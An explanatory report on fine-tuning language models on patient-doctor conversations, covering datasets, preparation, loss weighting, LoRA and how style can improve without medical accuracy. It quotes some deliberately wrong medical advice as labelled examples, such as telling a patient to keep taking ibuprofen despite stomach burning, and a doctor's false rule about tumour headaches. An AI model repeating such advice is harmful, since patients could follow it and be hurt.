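# Fine-tuning language models on patient-doctor conversations: effects on fluency and medical accuracy

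## What fine-tuning on medical conversations is meant to do

To fine-tune a language model on medical conversations, developers take a model that can already write and train it further on patients' messages to doctors and the doctors' replies. *ChatDoctor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early example, used about 100,000 exchanges from an online consultation website. Developers hope the chatbot will answer patients as a good doctor would, in both manner and medical content, but training can improve the manner without improving the content.

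### From raw text to a doctor's reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token, so a 150-word reply to a patient is about 200 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by picking one of these tokens, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

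Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Developers run trillions of tokens through the model, many of them from web pages, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts each next token better. At this stage, the model's medical knowledge comes from whatever medical writing is in that text. Barolo (2026) points out in *From Tokens To Agents* that the more common a pattern is in the training text, the more common it becomes in the output. The same applies to doctors' habits of phrasing during fine-tuning.

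A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may not answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked about the capital of France and continues with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this. Developers pair questions or instructions with suitable replies and train the model to reproduce each reply token by token. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes these datasets as smaller than the pretraining text and of higher quality. In medical conversations, the question is a patient's message and the reply is what a doctor typed. Training normally gives every token in the reply equal weight, whether it is part of a greeting or a dose.

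The base model here is the model before fine-tuning on medical conversations. Many writers use the term only for a model that has been pretrained and not yet fine-tuned, but developers often start from a chat model that already follows instructions. The fine-tuned model should then be compared with that chat model, because otherwise conversational skills it learned earlier will be wrongly attributed to the medical data.

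To test the fine-tuned model, developers set aside some conversations, give the model the patients' questions and compare its answers with the doctors' answers, which are called reference replies. A reference reply is one of many that might have helped the patient, and it can contain mistakes.

### Fluency, style match and medical accuracy

Fluency is how natural and well formed a reply is, whether or not it is true. Style match is how closely the reply resembles the training doctors' wording, length, greetings and tone. Medical accuracy means that the claims and advice are correct for the patient and leave out nothing that matters for safety.

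Suppose a patient writes, "I've taken ibuprofen for my back every day for two weeks and now my stomach burns after I eat. Should I keep taking it?" Here are four invented replies.

| Kind of reply | What the patient reads |
|---|---|
| Fluent and right | "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining, and that may well be what you're feeling. Stop taking it. Paracetamol (acetaminophen), within the dose on the packet, is easier on the stomach. If you vomit blood, pass black, tarry stools or feel faint, go to an emergency department straight away, because your stomach may be bleeding. See your doctor if the burning hasn't settled within a week." |
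| Fluent and wrong | "Hello, and thank you for your query. I understand your concern. Mild burning is common while the stomach adjusts to ibuprofen and is nothing to worry about. Continue the same dose for two more weeks and the discomfort should pass. Hope this helps. Take care." |
| Clumsy and right | "is ibuprofen do this probably. stop it. paracetamol ok, packet dose. black stool or blood in vomit or faint = emergency now, can be bleed. still burning 1 week see doctor" |
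| Correct, but without the warning | "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining, and that may well be what you're feeling. Stop taking it. Paracetamol (acetaminophen), within the dose on the packet, is easier on the stomach. See your doctor if the burning hasn't settled within a week." |

The wrong reply is probably the closest match in style of the four. It thanks the patient for the query, offers sympathy and ends with a friendly sign-off, as replies on consultation websites typically do. Several of the sample ChatDoctor replies in Li and colleagues' paper have the same pattern. But a patient who followed the wrong reply would keep taking the drug that is probably causing the harm.

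Fine-tuning a model to match doctors' style may make its writing less fluent than the base model's, because real doctors don't always write well. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*, describe doctors' online replies as informal, brief and sometimes incoherent, and attribute this to lack of time. They also report from a preliminary study that models trained only on such exchanges gave short, poorly presented answers.

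The reply without the warning is the hardest of the four to catch because every sentence in it is true and it shares most of its wording with the best reply. Its safety-net advice, the instructions on which signs should send the patient to urgent care or back to the doctor, is incomplete. It covers when to see a doctor about the burning but omits the signs of bleeding that call for emergency care. A reviewer who looks only for false statements will pass the reply, even though the missing sentence matters most if this patient has a bleeding ulcer.

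Omissions of this kind are common. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a safety test from 100 real cases in which physicians had written to specialists for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, so the test could count both harmful recommendations and omissions of something the patient needed. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors across the AI systems tested. The questions came from physicians, who can fill some gaps themselves, so the share may differ for patients' own messages, but patients are also less able to notice what is missing.

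Some evaluators now score medical accuracy separately from writing quality, which keeps good writing from making up for an error such as a wrong dose. In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) had seven physicians rate answers to questions about type 2 diabetes, with separate marks for accuracy, safety, clarity, completeness and whether the patient could act on the advice.

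### Why developers expected conversations to help

Fine-tuning on real conversations is partly meant to expose the model to the vague, wandering messages it will later have to answer. Li and colleagues observed that patients describe symptoms in casual, somewhat superficial language, and worried that artificially generated dialogues would be too specific and too similar to each other.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem they had in mind is real. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model rewrite 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinician's voice and two patient voices. One patient voice focused on money and work troubles, and the other used references to family and tradition and bodily metaphors. They then tested 12 open models on all the versions. Average accuracy was 63.5% on the clinical version and about 54% on the patient versions,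 an increase of 26% in wrong answers. In one case, the clinical text stated that the patient had no hallucinations, while the patient's version said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Most of the models treated this denial as a symptom and chose a form of dementia known for visual hallucinations.

The size of the drop is uncertain because no actual patient wrote the patient versions, which were also more than twice as long as the clinical ones and often contained extra details. The drop also doesn't show that fine-tuning on conversations would fix the problem, since both of the medically tuned models in the group lost accuracy too. Singh and colleagues halved the gap without any training, by having each model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary and then answer from it.

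Fine-tuning is also meant to teach a model how doctors respond to such messages. Zhang and colleagues complained that ChatGPT in 2023 declined to diagnose and hardly ever asked questions. In their example, a patient has a stomachache. ChatGPT lists general tips, including rest, a warm compress and over-the-counter medicine. The doctor asks where the pain is, how long it has lasted and what the patient ate the night before, and arrives at probable gastroenteritis. Example replies can plausibly teach a model to ask before advising, and to answer at a length and in words that a worried person can use.

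The same illustration also contains an error that the paper doesn't mention. The patient reports having eaten crayfish, but the doctor then explains the dangers of snail noodles. A model trained on this exchange learns to reproduce the error along with the good questions.

Developers hoped fine-tuning would teach models medical knowledge as well as a doctor's manner. Zhang and colleagues write of injecting this knowledge, and Li and colleagues describe their conversations as rich in medical terms and expertise. The small amount of data gives some reason to doubt that this would work. Li and colleagues started from a model pretrained on about one trillion tokens. Their 100,000 exchanges, cut off at 512 tokens each, come to at most 51 million tokens, or roughly one for every 20,000 in pretraining. A small, well-chosen collection might still supply facts missing from the web text or help the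 model use the knowledge it already has. But a model can learn a greeting that appears in thousands of replies far more easily than the right treatment for a condition that appears in three.

### Whether lay readers can tell

Evidence indicates that patients often can't spot bad medical advice, so a model that becomes more fluent without becoming more accurate could mislead them. Chen and colleagues use the term "fluency illusion" for polished language that makes advice seem more authoritative than its clinical content justifies.

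The most direct test is *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 patient questions from an online health platform, generated answers with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and had four physicians judge whether each answer was accurate. In one experiment, 96 lay readers each saw ten questions with answers, without knowing who or what had written the answers. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the answers by real doctors. They were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy answers as the others.

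That result calls for some caution. The "low accuracy" group included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate, so it mixes doubtful advice with plainly wrong advice. The physicians' judgement is also open to question. In a follow-up, those who knew which answers came from AI rated them well below the doctors' answers, while a separate group working blind found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the four physicians who had supplied the original labels were in the group that knew. The readers were also only imagining themselves as patients, and someone with the actual symptom might read more carefully or might accept reassurance too readily.

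In a later survey, lay readers seemed better at judging accuracy. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short chatbot exchanges about common complaints, five of them with inaccurate advice. Accuracy predicted trust better than anything else they measured, and inaccurate advice scored about two points lower on a seven-point scale. But between 11% and 36% of participants, depending on the exchange, agreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate. The lowest figure was for a reply that called heartburn never dangerous and told the user to ignore it, and the highest was for one that attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water. People seem more likely to miss plausible errors than crude ones, which matters because a fluent model's errors will mostly be plausible. However, five inaccurate replies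 are too few to establish a pattern, and Denecke and Gabarron labelled the advice themselves, without a clinician.

Newer models haven't obviously made the reader's job easier. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate the same answers from three commercial chatbots to 30 questions posted on a public forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots in accuracy, completeness and sense of urgency. The lay raters, who scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice, rated all three about equally. The lay group was small, with an average age of about 25, but the result is consistent with the 2024 study.

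None of these studies varied fluency while keeping the medical content fixed, so they can't show that fluency itself causes the misplaced trust. Denecke and Gabarron compared confident with tentative wording and found little difference. The studies do support the narrower claim that many readers don't notice when well-written advice is wrong. User ratings therefore can't replace a check of medical accuracy.

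### What a builder or reviewer has to find out

Anyone who builds a model fine-tuned on patient-doctor conversations, or judges a claim about one, needs answers to three questions. The first is what the model learned from fine-tuning. It may have picked up greetings, a typical reply length, the habit of asking questions back, some medical facts, or a mixture of these. Only a comparison with its base model on the same patient questions can show which.

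Li and colleagues compared ChatDoctor with ChatGPT using BERTScore, which measures how similar a reply is to a reference reply. A higher score means the reply is closer to what one doctor wrote.

The last question is whether the advice became more correct. To answer it, someone with medical knowledge has to check the claims against the patient's case and look for omissions, either directly or by building a test that does this. Without that check, developers might record it as progress when a model that used to give the ibuprofen patient the plain, correct reply switches to the courteous, wrong one.

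## Choosing and preparing the conversations

A model learns from good and bad replies alike, so the choice of conversations limits what it can learn about medicine and about talking to patients. Several large collections are free to download, but their size is little evidence that the doctors' advice was right.

### Where the conversations come from

Consultation websites are the easiest source. Li and colleagues trained ChatDoctor on HealthCareMagic-100k, a set of exchanges from the website HealthCareMagic, and took about 10,000 more from another site, iCliniq, for testing. *MedDialog* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2020) had already gathered 257,454 English consultations from the same two sites, covering 96 specialties and the years 2008 to 2020. *Medical Question Summarization with Entity-driven Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports that the English part of MedDialog has 226,395 exchanges from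 HealthCareMagic and 31,064 from iCliniq. MedDialog may therefore contain the reference replies in an iCliniq test set, so anyone who trains on one and tests on the other should check for duplicates first.

These collections contain real patients' wording and a wide range of complaints. But the English consultations in MedDialog have exactly two messages each, one from the patient and one from the doctor. When the doctor asks a question, the training data don't show how the patient's answer changed the advice. He and colleagues argue that the variety of patients greatly reduces population bias, but they give no figures on age, income or nationality, and people who consult a doctor online are not a random sample of the population.

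Chinese collections have more back-and-forth. The Chinese part of MedDialog, from the site haodf.com, averages about 3.5 messages per consultation. Its size is unclear because He and colleagues give it as 1.1 million consultations in one place and 3.4 million in another. In *Zhongjing*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built CMtMedQA, a set of about 70,000 multi-turn dialogues from 14 medical departments, to train their model, also called Zhongjing. They included many questions from doctors so that the model would learn to ask as well as answer. A model trained on these collections for use in another country would also learn Chinese prescribing and referral habits.

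Hospital portal messages, such as those in the Vanderbilt and Dartmouth collections, come from patients writing to a clinic that already treats them. The clinician can read the patient's record and will often see the patient again, which should make the advice better grounded. But privacy rules prevent most outside developers from accessing these messages, and many replies make little sense without the record.

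Builders can avoid the privacy problem by having a language model write the conversations. Li and colleagues released GenMedGPT-5k, a set of about 5,000 exchanges that ChatGPT wrote. In their paper, they argue for using real conversations instead and don't describe how they made the synthetic ones.

In *NoteChat*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) generate dialogues from published case reports. They first extract the medical terms to make a checklist. Two copies of ChatGPT then play doctor and patient and work through the checklist, and a final step makes the dialogue more colloquial. The resulting set has about 30,000 dialogues, averaging 21 messages each. The same team had argued in *UMASS_BioNLP at MEDIQA-Chat 2023* (2023) that question-and-answer collections lack the logical order of a real consultation, in which each question guides the patient towards the next useful detail.

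Five medical practitioners reviewed samples and found that the synthetic dialogues covered too much of the case report. Some of the patients also sounded like clinicians. In a dialogue that GPT-4 wrote for comparison, the patient recites the findings of neck scans in three positions. Training on such dialogues gives a model few examples of patients who leave out the important symptom. Case reports also tend to describe unusual illnesses, and Wang and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained on their data may overtreat patients with common ones.

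In *Quantifying Atomic Knowledge in Self-Diagnosis for Chinese Medical LLMs*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that models retained more medical facts after fine-tuning on distilled data, meaning text written by a stronger model, than after fine-tuning on real consultations with doctors. They tested one fact at a time and gave a model credit only if it accepted the true statement and rejected its negation. They attribute the result to doctors seldom explaining the medicine behind their advice to patients. The test may also favour distilled data, because models must answer "correct" or "incorrect" and then give a reason, which is closer to how ChatGPT writes than to how a busy doctor does.

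### What a doctor's reply carries besides medicine

Much of a doctor's reply depends on circumstances that the model doesn't share. The sample consultations in the papers by He and colleagues and Li and colleagues include examples.

| In the doctor's reply | Likely reason | What a model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| "The picture is not very clear" | A parent had sent a photo of a baby's eye | To comment on a photo that nobody sent |
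| A request to have a neck X-ray and "show me it later on" | The doctor expected to hear from the patient again | To offer a follow-up that may never happen |
| Advice to lose weight, though the patient's message doesn't mention her weight | The doctor saw a form, or guessed | To assume facts about the patient |
| "consult an eye care ophthalmologist online" | The website's standard closing line | To advertise online consultations, here just after telling a patient to rush to hospital |

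The doctor who mentioned the photo had a reason to, but when a text-only model writes the same sentence, it is a hallucination learned from the training data. Deleting every reply that mentions a scan or a record would remove many of these sentences, but also cases in which the doctor had the best information.

Greetings and sign-offs do less harm, but they are hard to remove. Li and colleagues erased details that identified doctors and patients, but in their sample outputs ChatDoctor still thanks a patient for "your contact to Chat Doctor" and signs another reply "Best wishes, Chat Doctor". They had probably replaced the names in the training replies with the model's name and left the surrounding wording intact.

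Reassurance is riskier because it makes a medical claim. A doctor who tells a patient not to worry may have weighed the symptoms first, but the written reply may contain only the reassurance. ChatDoctor began its answer to a patient who feared a brain tumour by saying there was no need to worry about one, before giving any reason. A model that learns to open with reassurance as a courtesy will sometimes reassure a patient who should worry.

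Doctors who are short of time often state a conclusion without the reasoning, so the model can't learn that reasoning from their replies. Longer replies can also omit safety-net advice. The English example in He et al. concerns a 39-year-old woman who had had chest pain on and off for four days. The doctor discusses acid reflux, muscle pain, vitamin B12, diet and exercise at length and lists an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but never tells her which symptoms should send her to an emergency department. A model trained on many such replies learns that an answer about chest pain can omit this warning.

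### Errors in the replies

Nobody appears to have published a clinician audit of the replies in HealthCareMagic-100k or the iCliniq set. Some dataset papers warn of errors. For example, *Huatuo-26M, a Large-scale Chinese Medical QA Dataset* (2023) says that online doctors may make mistakes, especially when patients leave things out, and that the collection is too large for experts to check by hand.

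*SafeMed-R1* (2026) shows roughly how much work a full check would take. Over two months, 160 physicians reviewed 362,130 candidate questions, answers and written-out reasoning. They kept 311,088 items and revised about 16% of those, and at least two clinicians had to approve each one. That comes to roughly 65 approvals per physician per day with no days off, a pace at which reviewers will miss things. The items weren't patient-doctor conversations, so the 16% revision rate can't be used to estimate the error rate on consultation websites. A builder who only wants to estimate that error rate can have clinicians check 400 randomly chosen replies, which is far less work and gives an estimate within about five percentage points.

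Such a check might find replies like this one from the iCliniq set. A patient with a heavy cold had a headache behind the right eye and temple that got worse with coughing or bending over. The patient had had similar headaches before and feared a brain tumour. The doctor diagnosed probable sinusitis and said that a brain tumour headache "will be on both sides, more in forehead", and that the patient would also be vomiting.

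This rule is wrong. *Headache attributed to intracranial neoplasm*, in the International Classification of Headache Disorders (ICHD-3), lists no feature that is unique to tumour headaches. Tumours next to the skull or the brain's outer lining tend to cause pain on their own side. The entry lists four characteristics, any one of which is enough, including nausea or vomiting and pain that gets worse with straining. A review on the neurology reference site MedLink reports that, across studies, 18% to 72% of patients had pain on both sides and 18% to 60% had nausea and vomiting. The doctor's claim about the forehead is better supported, since that is the most common place for the pain.

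The doctor's conclusion may still have been right. MedLink puts the risk of a brain tumour at about 0.15% in people with a new headache of no clear type, and this patient had an obvious cold. But the doctor should have commented on the cough, and didn't. NICE's *Headaches in over 12s* (2012, last updated June 2025), the guideline for England, recommends that clinicians evaluate headaches triggered by coughing and consider further tests. Coughing seems to have worsened this patient's headache rather than triggered it, so the advice may not strictly apply. The doctor also gave no warning signs to watch for. The reply ends with the words "CT brain and CT paranasal sinuses", probably pasted from a separate form field.

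Li and colleagues used this reply as a reference and called the iCliniq doctors' answers the "ground truth". A model that repeats the false rule would match the reference more closely than one that corrects it. The same exchange may also be in MedDialog, where it would be training material. A model that learned the rule could wrongly reassure a patient whose tumour causes pain on one side and no vomiting.

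Migraine is also a reasonable diagnosis. According to NICE, it can be one-sided and usually lasts 4 to 72 hours in adults, and one of the patient's earlier headaches had lasted from mid-afternoon until the next morning. ChatGPT suggested tension headache or migraine, and Li and colleagues counted this against it because the iCliniq doctor had said sinusitis. A second doctor might have agreed with ChatGPT, or asked more questions before deciding.

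Doctors also differ about what makes a good answer. *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors answering patients' queries, found that some wanted answers tailored to each patient while others preferred standard wording. With only one reply per question, developers can't tell what is medically necessary from what one doctor prefers. Several independent replies to the same question would show where doctors agree, but the large public collections seldom have them.

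Other replies were correct when written but are now wrong. Topiramate, a drug that helps prevent migraine, can harm an unborn child. In its December 2021 guideline, NICE told doctors to offer topiramate or propranolol after discussing the risks and the need for effective contraception. Under the 2025 version, women who could become pregnant shouldn't take topiramate for migraine unless they meet the conditions of a pregnancy prevention programme. MedDialog's consultations end in 2020, so any advice they contain on topiramate predates this restriction. If a dataset doesn't record the date of each reply, its builders can't use age to find outdated ones.

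The base model is likely to know some outdated advice already. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight language models on questions drawn from systematic reviews, including 512 on which the medical consensus had changed, and found that all eight relied on outdated knowledge. Fine-tuning on old consultations could reinforce that outdated advice. A reviewer should look for answers that combine old and new guidance as well as plainly outdated ones. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) puts these mixed answers in a separate category, and they may be harder to spot because part of the advice is current.

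### What preparation changes and what it leaves in place

Many builders begin by dropping short exchanges. Li and colleagues filtered them out automatically because most didn't answer anything useful. *MidMed* (2023), a smaller Chinese dataset based on MedDialog, kept only dialogues with more than four messages because shorter ones were usually poor. The same rule would delete every English consultation in MedDialog. Dropping short replies removes empty answers and teaches the model to write longer ones. It also removes good short answers, such as an instruction to go to hospital immediately, and keeps long wrong ones.

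Correcting the grammar mostly affects fluency. Li and colleagues ran their conversations through LanguageTool, a grammar checker. Such a tool can fix the grammar of a doctor's false sentence about tumour headaches but leave the false claim in place. It may also introduce errors by changing drug names it doesn't recognise, so a builder should compare drug names and doses before and after the correction.

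Li and colleagues report filtering out replies with errors by hand, the only step in their preparation aimed at medical accuracy. Reading 100,000 replies at one minute each would take one person about 42 working weeks. They don't report who did the filtering, what counted as an error or how many replies they removed, so readers can't tell whether it caught subtle mistakes or only obvious ones.

Automatic scoring is much faster. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Aqulia-Med LLM*, pooled six public datasets, including MedDialog and ChatDoctor's, and used two models to rate how complex each question was and how good the reply was. They multiplied the two scores and kept the examples above a threshold. For longer dialogues, they also tested whether the turns belong together by comparing how well a language model predicts a turn with and without the earlier ones. A turn is probably unrelated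 to the earlier turns if they make it harder to predict, and probably repetitive if they make it far too easy to predict.

These scores help remove incoherent and redundant text, and the quality model may catch some obvious medical mistakes. But Zhao and colleagues describe no check by clinicians. The invented reply telling the ibuprofen patient to keep taking the drug could easily score well because it is polite, relevant and well organised.

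Having a stronger model rewrite the replies changes the style most. For their dataset, CMtMedQA, Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite doctors' terse replies in a uniform, professional and friendly style so that they wouldn't make the trained model less fluent. They left the patients' questions unchanged, but had GPT-3.5 expand some very short exchanges into multi-turn dialogues. The dataset therefore contains real questions, but GPT-3.5 partly wrote the answers and may have invented some of the turns.

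Rewriting can add explanation that a doctor had no time to type, but it can also turn a brief mistake into a detailed and convincing one. Yang and colleagues tried to catch errors by having GPT-3.5 filter out poor dialogues using facts from a medical knowledge graph, a database of links between diseases, symptoms and treatments. Such a database can show that a drug treats a condition, but it is less likely to show that the drug is wrong for a particular patient or that the reply omits a warning.

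Doctors could check the rewritten replies, but they may be too ready to accept them. In one part of *Editing with AI*, doctors received answers drafted by a language model and could edit them directly. They changed only 34 of 144, partly because most of the drafts were good. When they did edit, they usually made the answers shorter, and they deleted material much more often than they added any. One doctor remarked that such answers "can manipulate our thinking", and a reviewer who mainly trims won't reliably notice what is missing. Reviewers who list the essential advice before they see the draft would be less influenced by it.

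Builders can also mix doctors' conversations with other data. Zhang and colleagues combined 61,400 instructions and answers generated with ChatGPT with 69,768 single-turn exchanges from doctors, and added conversations from both sources. They wanted the model to write as clearly and in as much detail as ChatGPT, and to ask questions and commit to a diagnosis as doctors do. They also rate doctors' accuracy as high and ChatGPT's as low, but the only example they give is ChatGPT misunderstanding a Chinese saying about right-angled triangles, which isn't evidence about its medical accuracy.

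Yang and colleagues mixed single-turn and multi-turn consultations with medical language tasks, such as recognising symptoms in a text, and with general conversation. They included the general conversation to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities while learning new ones. They warn that too much distilled data teaches a model to imitate GPT's manner of speaking without its abilities, though their own rewritten replies carry some of the same risk. Mixing can make a model more versatile and dilute the habits of any one source, but it doesn't correct the replies themselves. When two sources give conflicting advice, mixing them doesn't show the model which is right.

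## What the training step changes in the model

Fine-tuning treats every reply left after data preparation as the right answer, and most of the tokens in a reply carry no medical content, so the model's style changes quickly. The effect on medical knowledge is harder to predict. Since 2023, researchers have found that fine-tuning can leave a model's knowledge unchanged, make it easier to elicit, add to it or damage it.

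### What the loss counts

Training needs a number for how badly the model predicts the example replies, and the usual choice is cross-entropy loss. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *When Metrics Disagree*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B on the synthetic GenMedGPT-5k conversations and give the loss as

L = −(1/T) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens in the reply, and xₜ is the token at position t. P is the probability the model assigned to that token, given the patient's message and the earlier part of the reply. A token with a probability of 100% adds nothing to the sum. One at 50% adds 0.69, and one at 5% adds 3.0.

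Every token has the same weight in this average, so "Hi, thank you for your query", at about seven tokens, counts about seven times as much as the number in a dose, which may be a single token. In the reply to the ibuprofen patient, "Stop taking it" and "Keep taking it" also differ by only one token.

In an invented example, a doctor's reply has 60 tokens. Greeting, sympathy and ordinary phrasing make up 50 of them, and the other 10 carry the clinical content.

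| Part of the reply | Tokens | Mean loss before | Mean loss after | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 50 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 60 |
| Clinical content | 10 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Whole reply | 60 | 2.17 | 1.15 | 61 |

The mean loss almost halves, and 98% of the fall comes from style tokens. The probability the model assigns to a typical style token rises from about 14% to 45%, while the probability for a typical clinical token rises from 5.0% to 5.5%. A developer who watches only the mean will think the training is going well, although the model is hardly any better at predicting the medical content. The developer could see this by logging the loss on drug names, doses and warning signs separately. Even a low clinical loss only means that the model predicts what the doctor wrote, including the doctor's mistakes.

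Although all tokens count equally in the average, a token changes the model's weights more when the model gave it a lower probability. A clinical token at 5% therefore has a larger effect than a greeting token at 45%. But the effects of thousands of near-identical greetings add up, while those of many clinical tokens don't, because the right drug depends on the patient.

The formula does not penalize the model for leaving out information that the doctor also left out. The end of a reply is a token, so the model learns to stop where the doctors did, even if a warning is missing. A model trained on brief replies will tend to stop early and can miss safety-net advice, which often comes last. A length limit can have a similar effect by cutting off the end of long examples, as ChatDoctor's 512-token limit may have done.

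Reply length also affects how much each example counts. Sun and colleagues' formula divides by the length of the reply, so a token in a 30-token reply has five times the weight of a token in a 150-token reply. Other training code averages over all the tokens in a batch of examples, which gives longer replies more influence. Builders should check which method their software uses, especially if their data mix terse doctors with long-winded ones.

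### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and the learning rate

In full fine-tuning, the training code can change every weight in the model. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, write it as

W(fine-tuned) = W(pretrained) + (α/r) × A × B

W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is a small number that limits how complicated the change to W can be, and α scales the size of that change. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as the about 16.8 million in W. Small teams use LoRA because this saves a lot of memory.

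Biderman and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on Llama-2-7B, an older model, using roughly 100,000 or more question-and-answer pairs in programming or mathematics. In programming, full fine-tuning reached 49.7% on a test of writing working code. LoRA reached 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. They also measured forgetting, with tests of common sense and school science. After training on the programming data, the average score on these tests was 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64. Training on the mathematics data caused less forgetting, and LoRA at rank 256 caused nearly as much as full fine-tuning. Forgetting tended to increase with longer training.

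Later work qualifies both halves of that paper's title. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* summarises 2025 research from the company Thinking Machines, which found that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) confirmed that LoRA generally forgets less, even when both methods fit the training data equally well, but found that it can forget more at large learning rates. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a model trained with plain LoRA still lost a substantial part of its earlier performance, and adding a penalty for moving away from the original weights reduced that drop by roughly four percentage points.

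The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* says it is usually the most important setting and that LoRA typically needs a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. According to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, the best rate also depends on the size of the matrices LoRA adds. A medical model trained at too low a rate may learn little beyond the doctors' greetings, because those are easiest to learn, and too high a rate can overwrite what the model learned earlier. Builders who raise the learning rate for LoRA therefore shouldn't assume that LoRA will protect the model's existing knowledge. They need to try several rates and test for forgetting at each one.

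### Imitating a style without the ability behind it

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning can copy a model's manner without its ability comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations, at a time when many developers were training small open models on its answers. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which system had written which. They rated around 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

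The style had moved very close to ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues also compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, to find out how close an imitation could reasonably get.

| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | Before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
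| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |

Most of the change in tone, length and word choice came within the first 20 million tokens. A collection the size of ChatDoctor's (up to 51 million tokens) is therefore probably large enough to transfer most of a style.

Factual knowledge, however, declined. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 17% before training and 10% after it, and the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15%. ChatGPT scored 31%. Starting from a larger model helped more than adding imitation data did.

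In the same paper, however, Gudibande and colleagues raised the scores of the same base models by training them on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written to resemble those in the test. The smaller model's score rose from 17% to 22% and the larger model's from 20% to 27%. Such a small set can't have supplied many of the facts in the test, so the models had probably learned to make better use of facts they already held.

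Format may explain part of both results. The test gives credit only for an exact match, so a model that has learned to chat can lose marks when it gives a correct answer within a paragraph, while a model trained on answers of a few words can gain marks. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drops to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the test gives three worked examples or none, which makes the effect of format hard to judge. The models are old, and current open models start with far more knowledge, but the experiment is still another reason to distrust lay ratings of a fine-tuned model.

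### New facts, and what happens to the old ones

Doctors' replies will contain some facts that the base model lacks. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied the effect of fine-tuning on such facts, using Google's PaLM 2-S and simple questions about people, places and works. They first tested what the model knew by asking each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collecting 170 answers to each. They called a fact unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with varying shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

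The number of epochs, or complete passes through the training data, made a large difference. After five to ten epochs, when accuracy on questions set aside for checking was highest, the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 epochs, the model had learned every example but answered questions about other facts less accurately. When half the training examples were known and half unknown, accuracy on the test questions fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

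Training only on unknown facts did the most damage. Overall accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on the questions the base model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues count these errors as hallucinations because the model had given the right answer before. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. For example, training on the location of a place could lead to a wrong answer about who founded a company.

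They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% for ordinary training, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. That could be a good tradeoff for medical advice, provided that the model doesn't also withhold urgent warnings.

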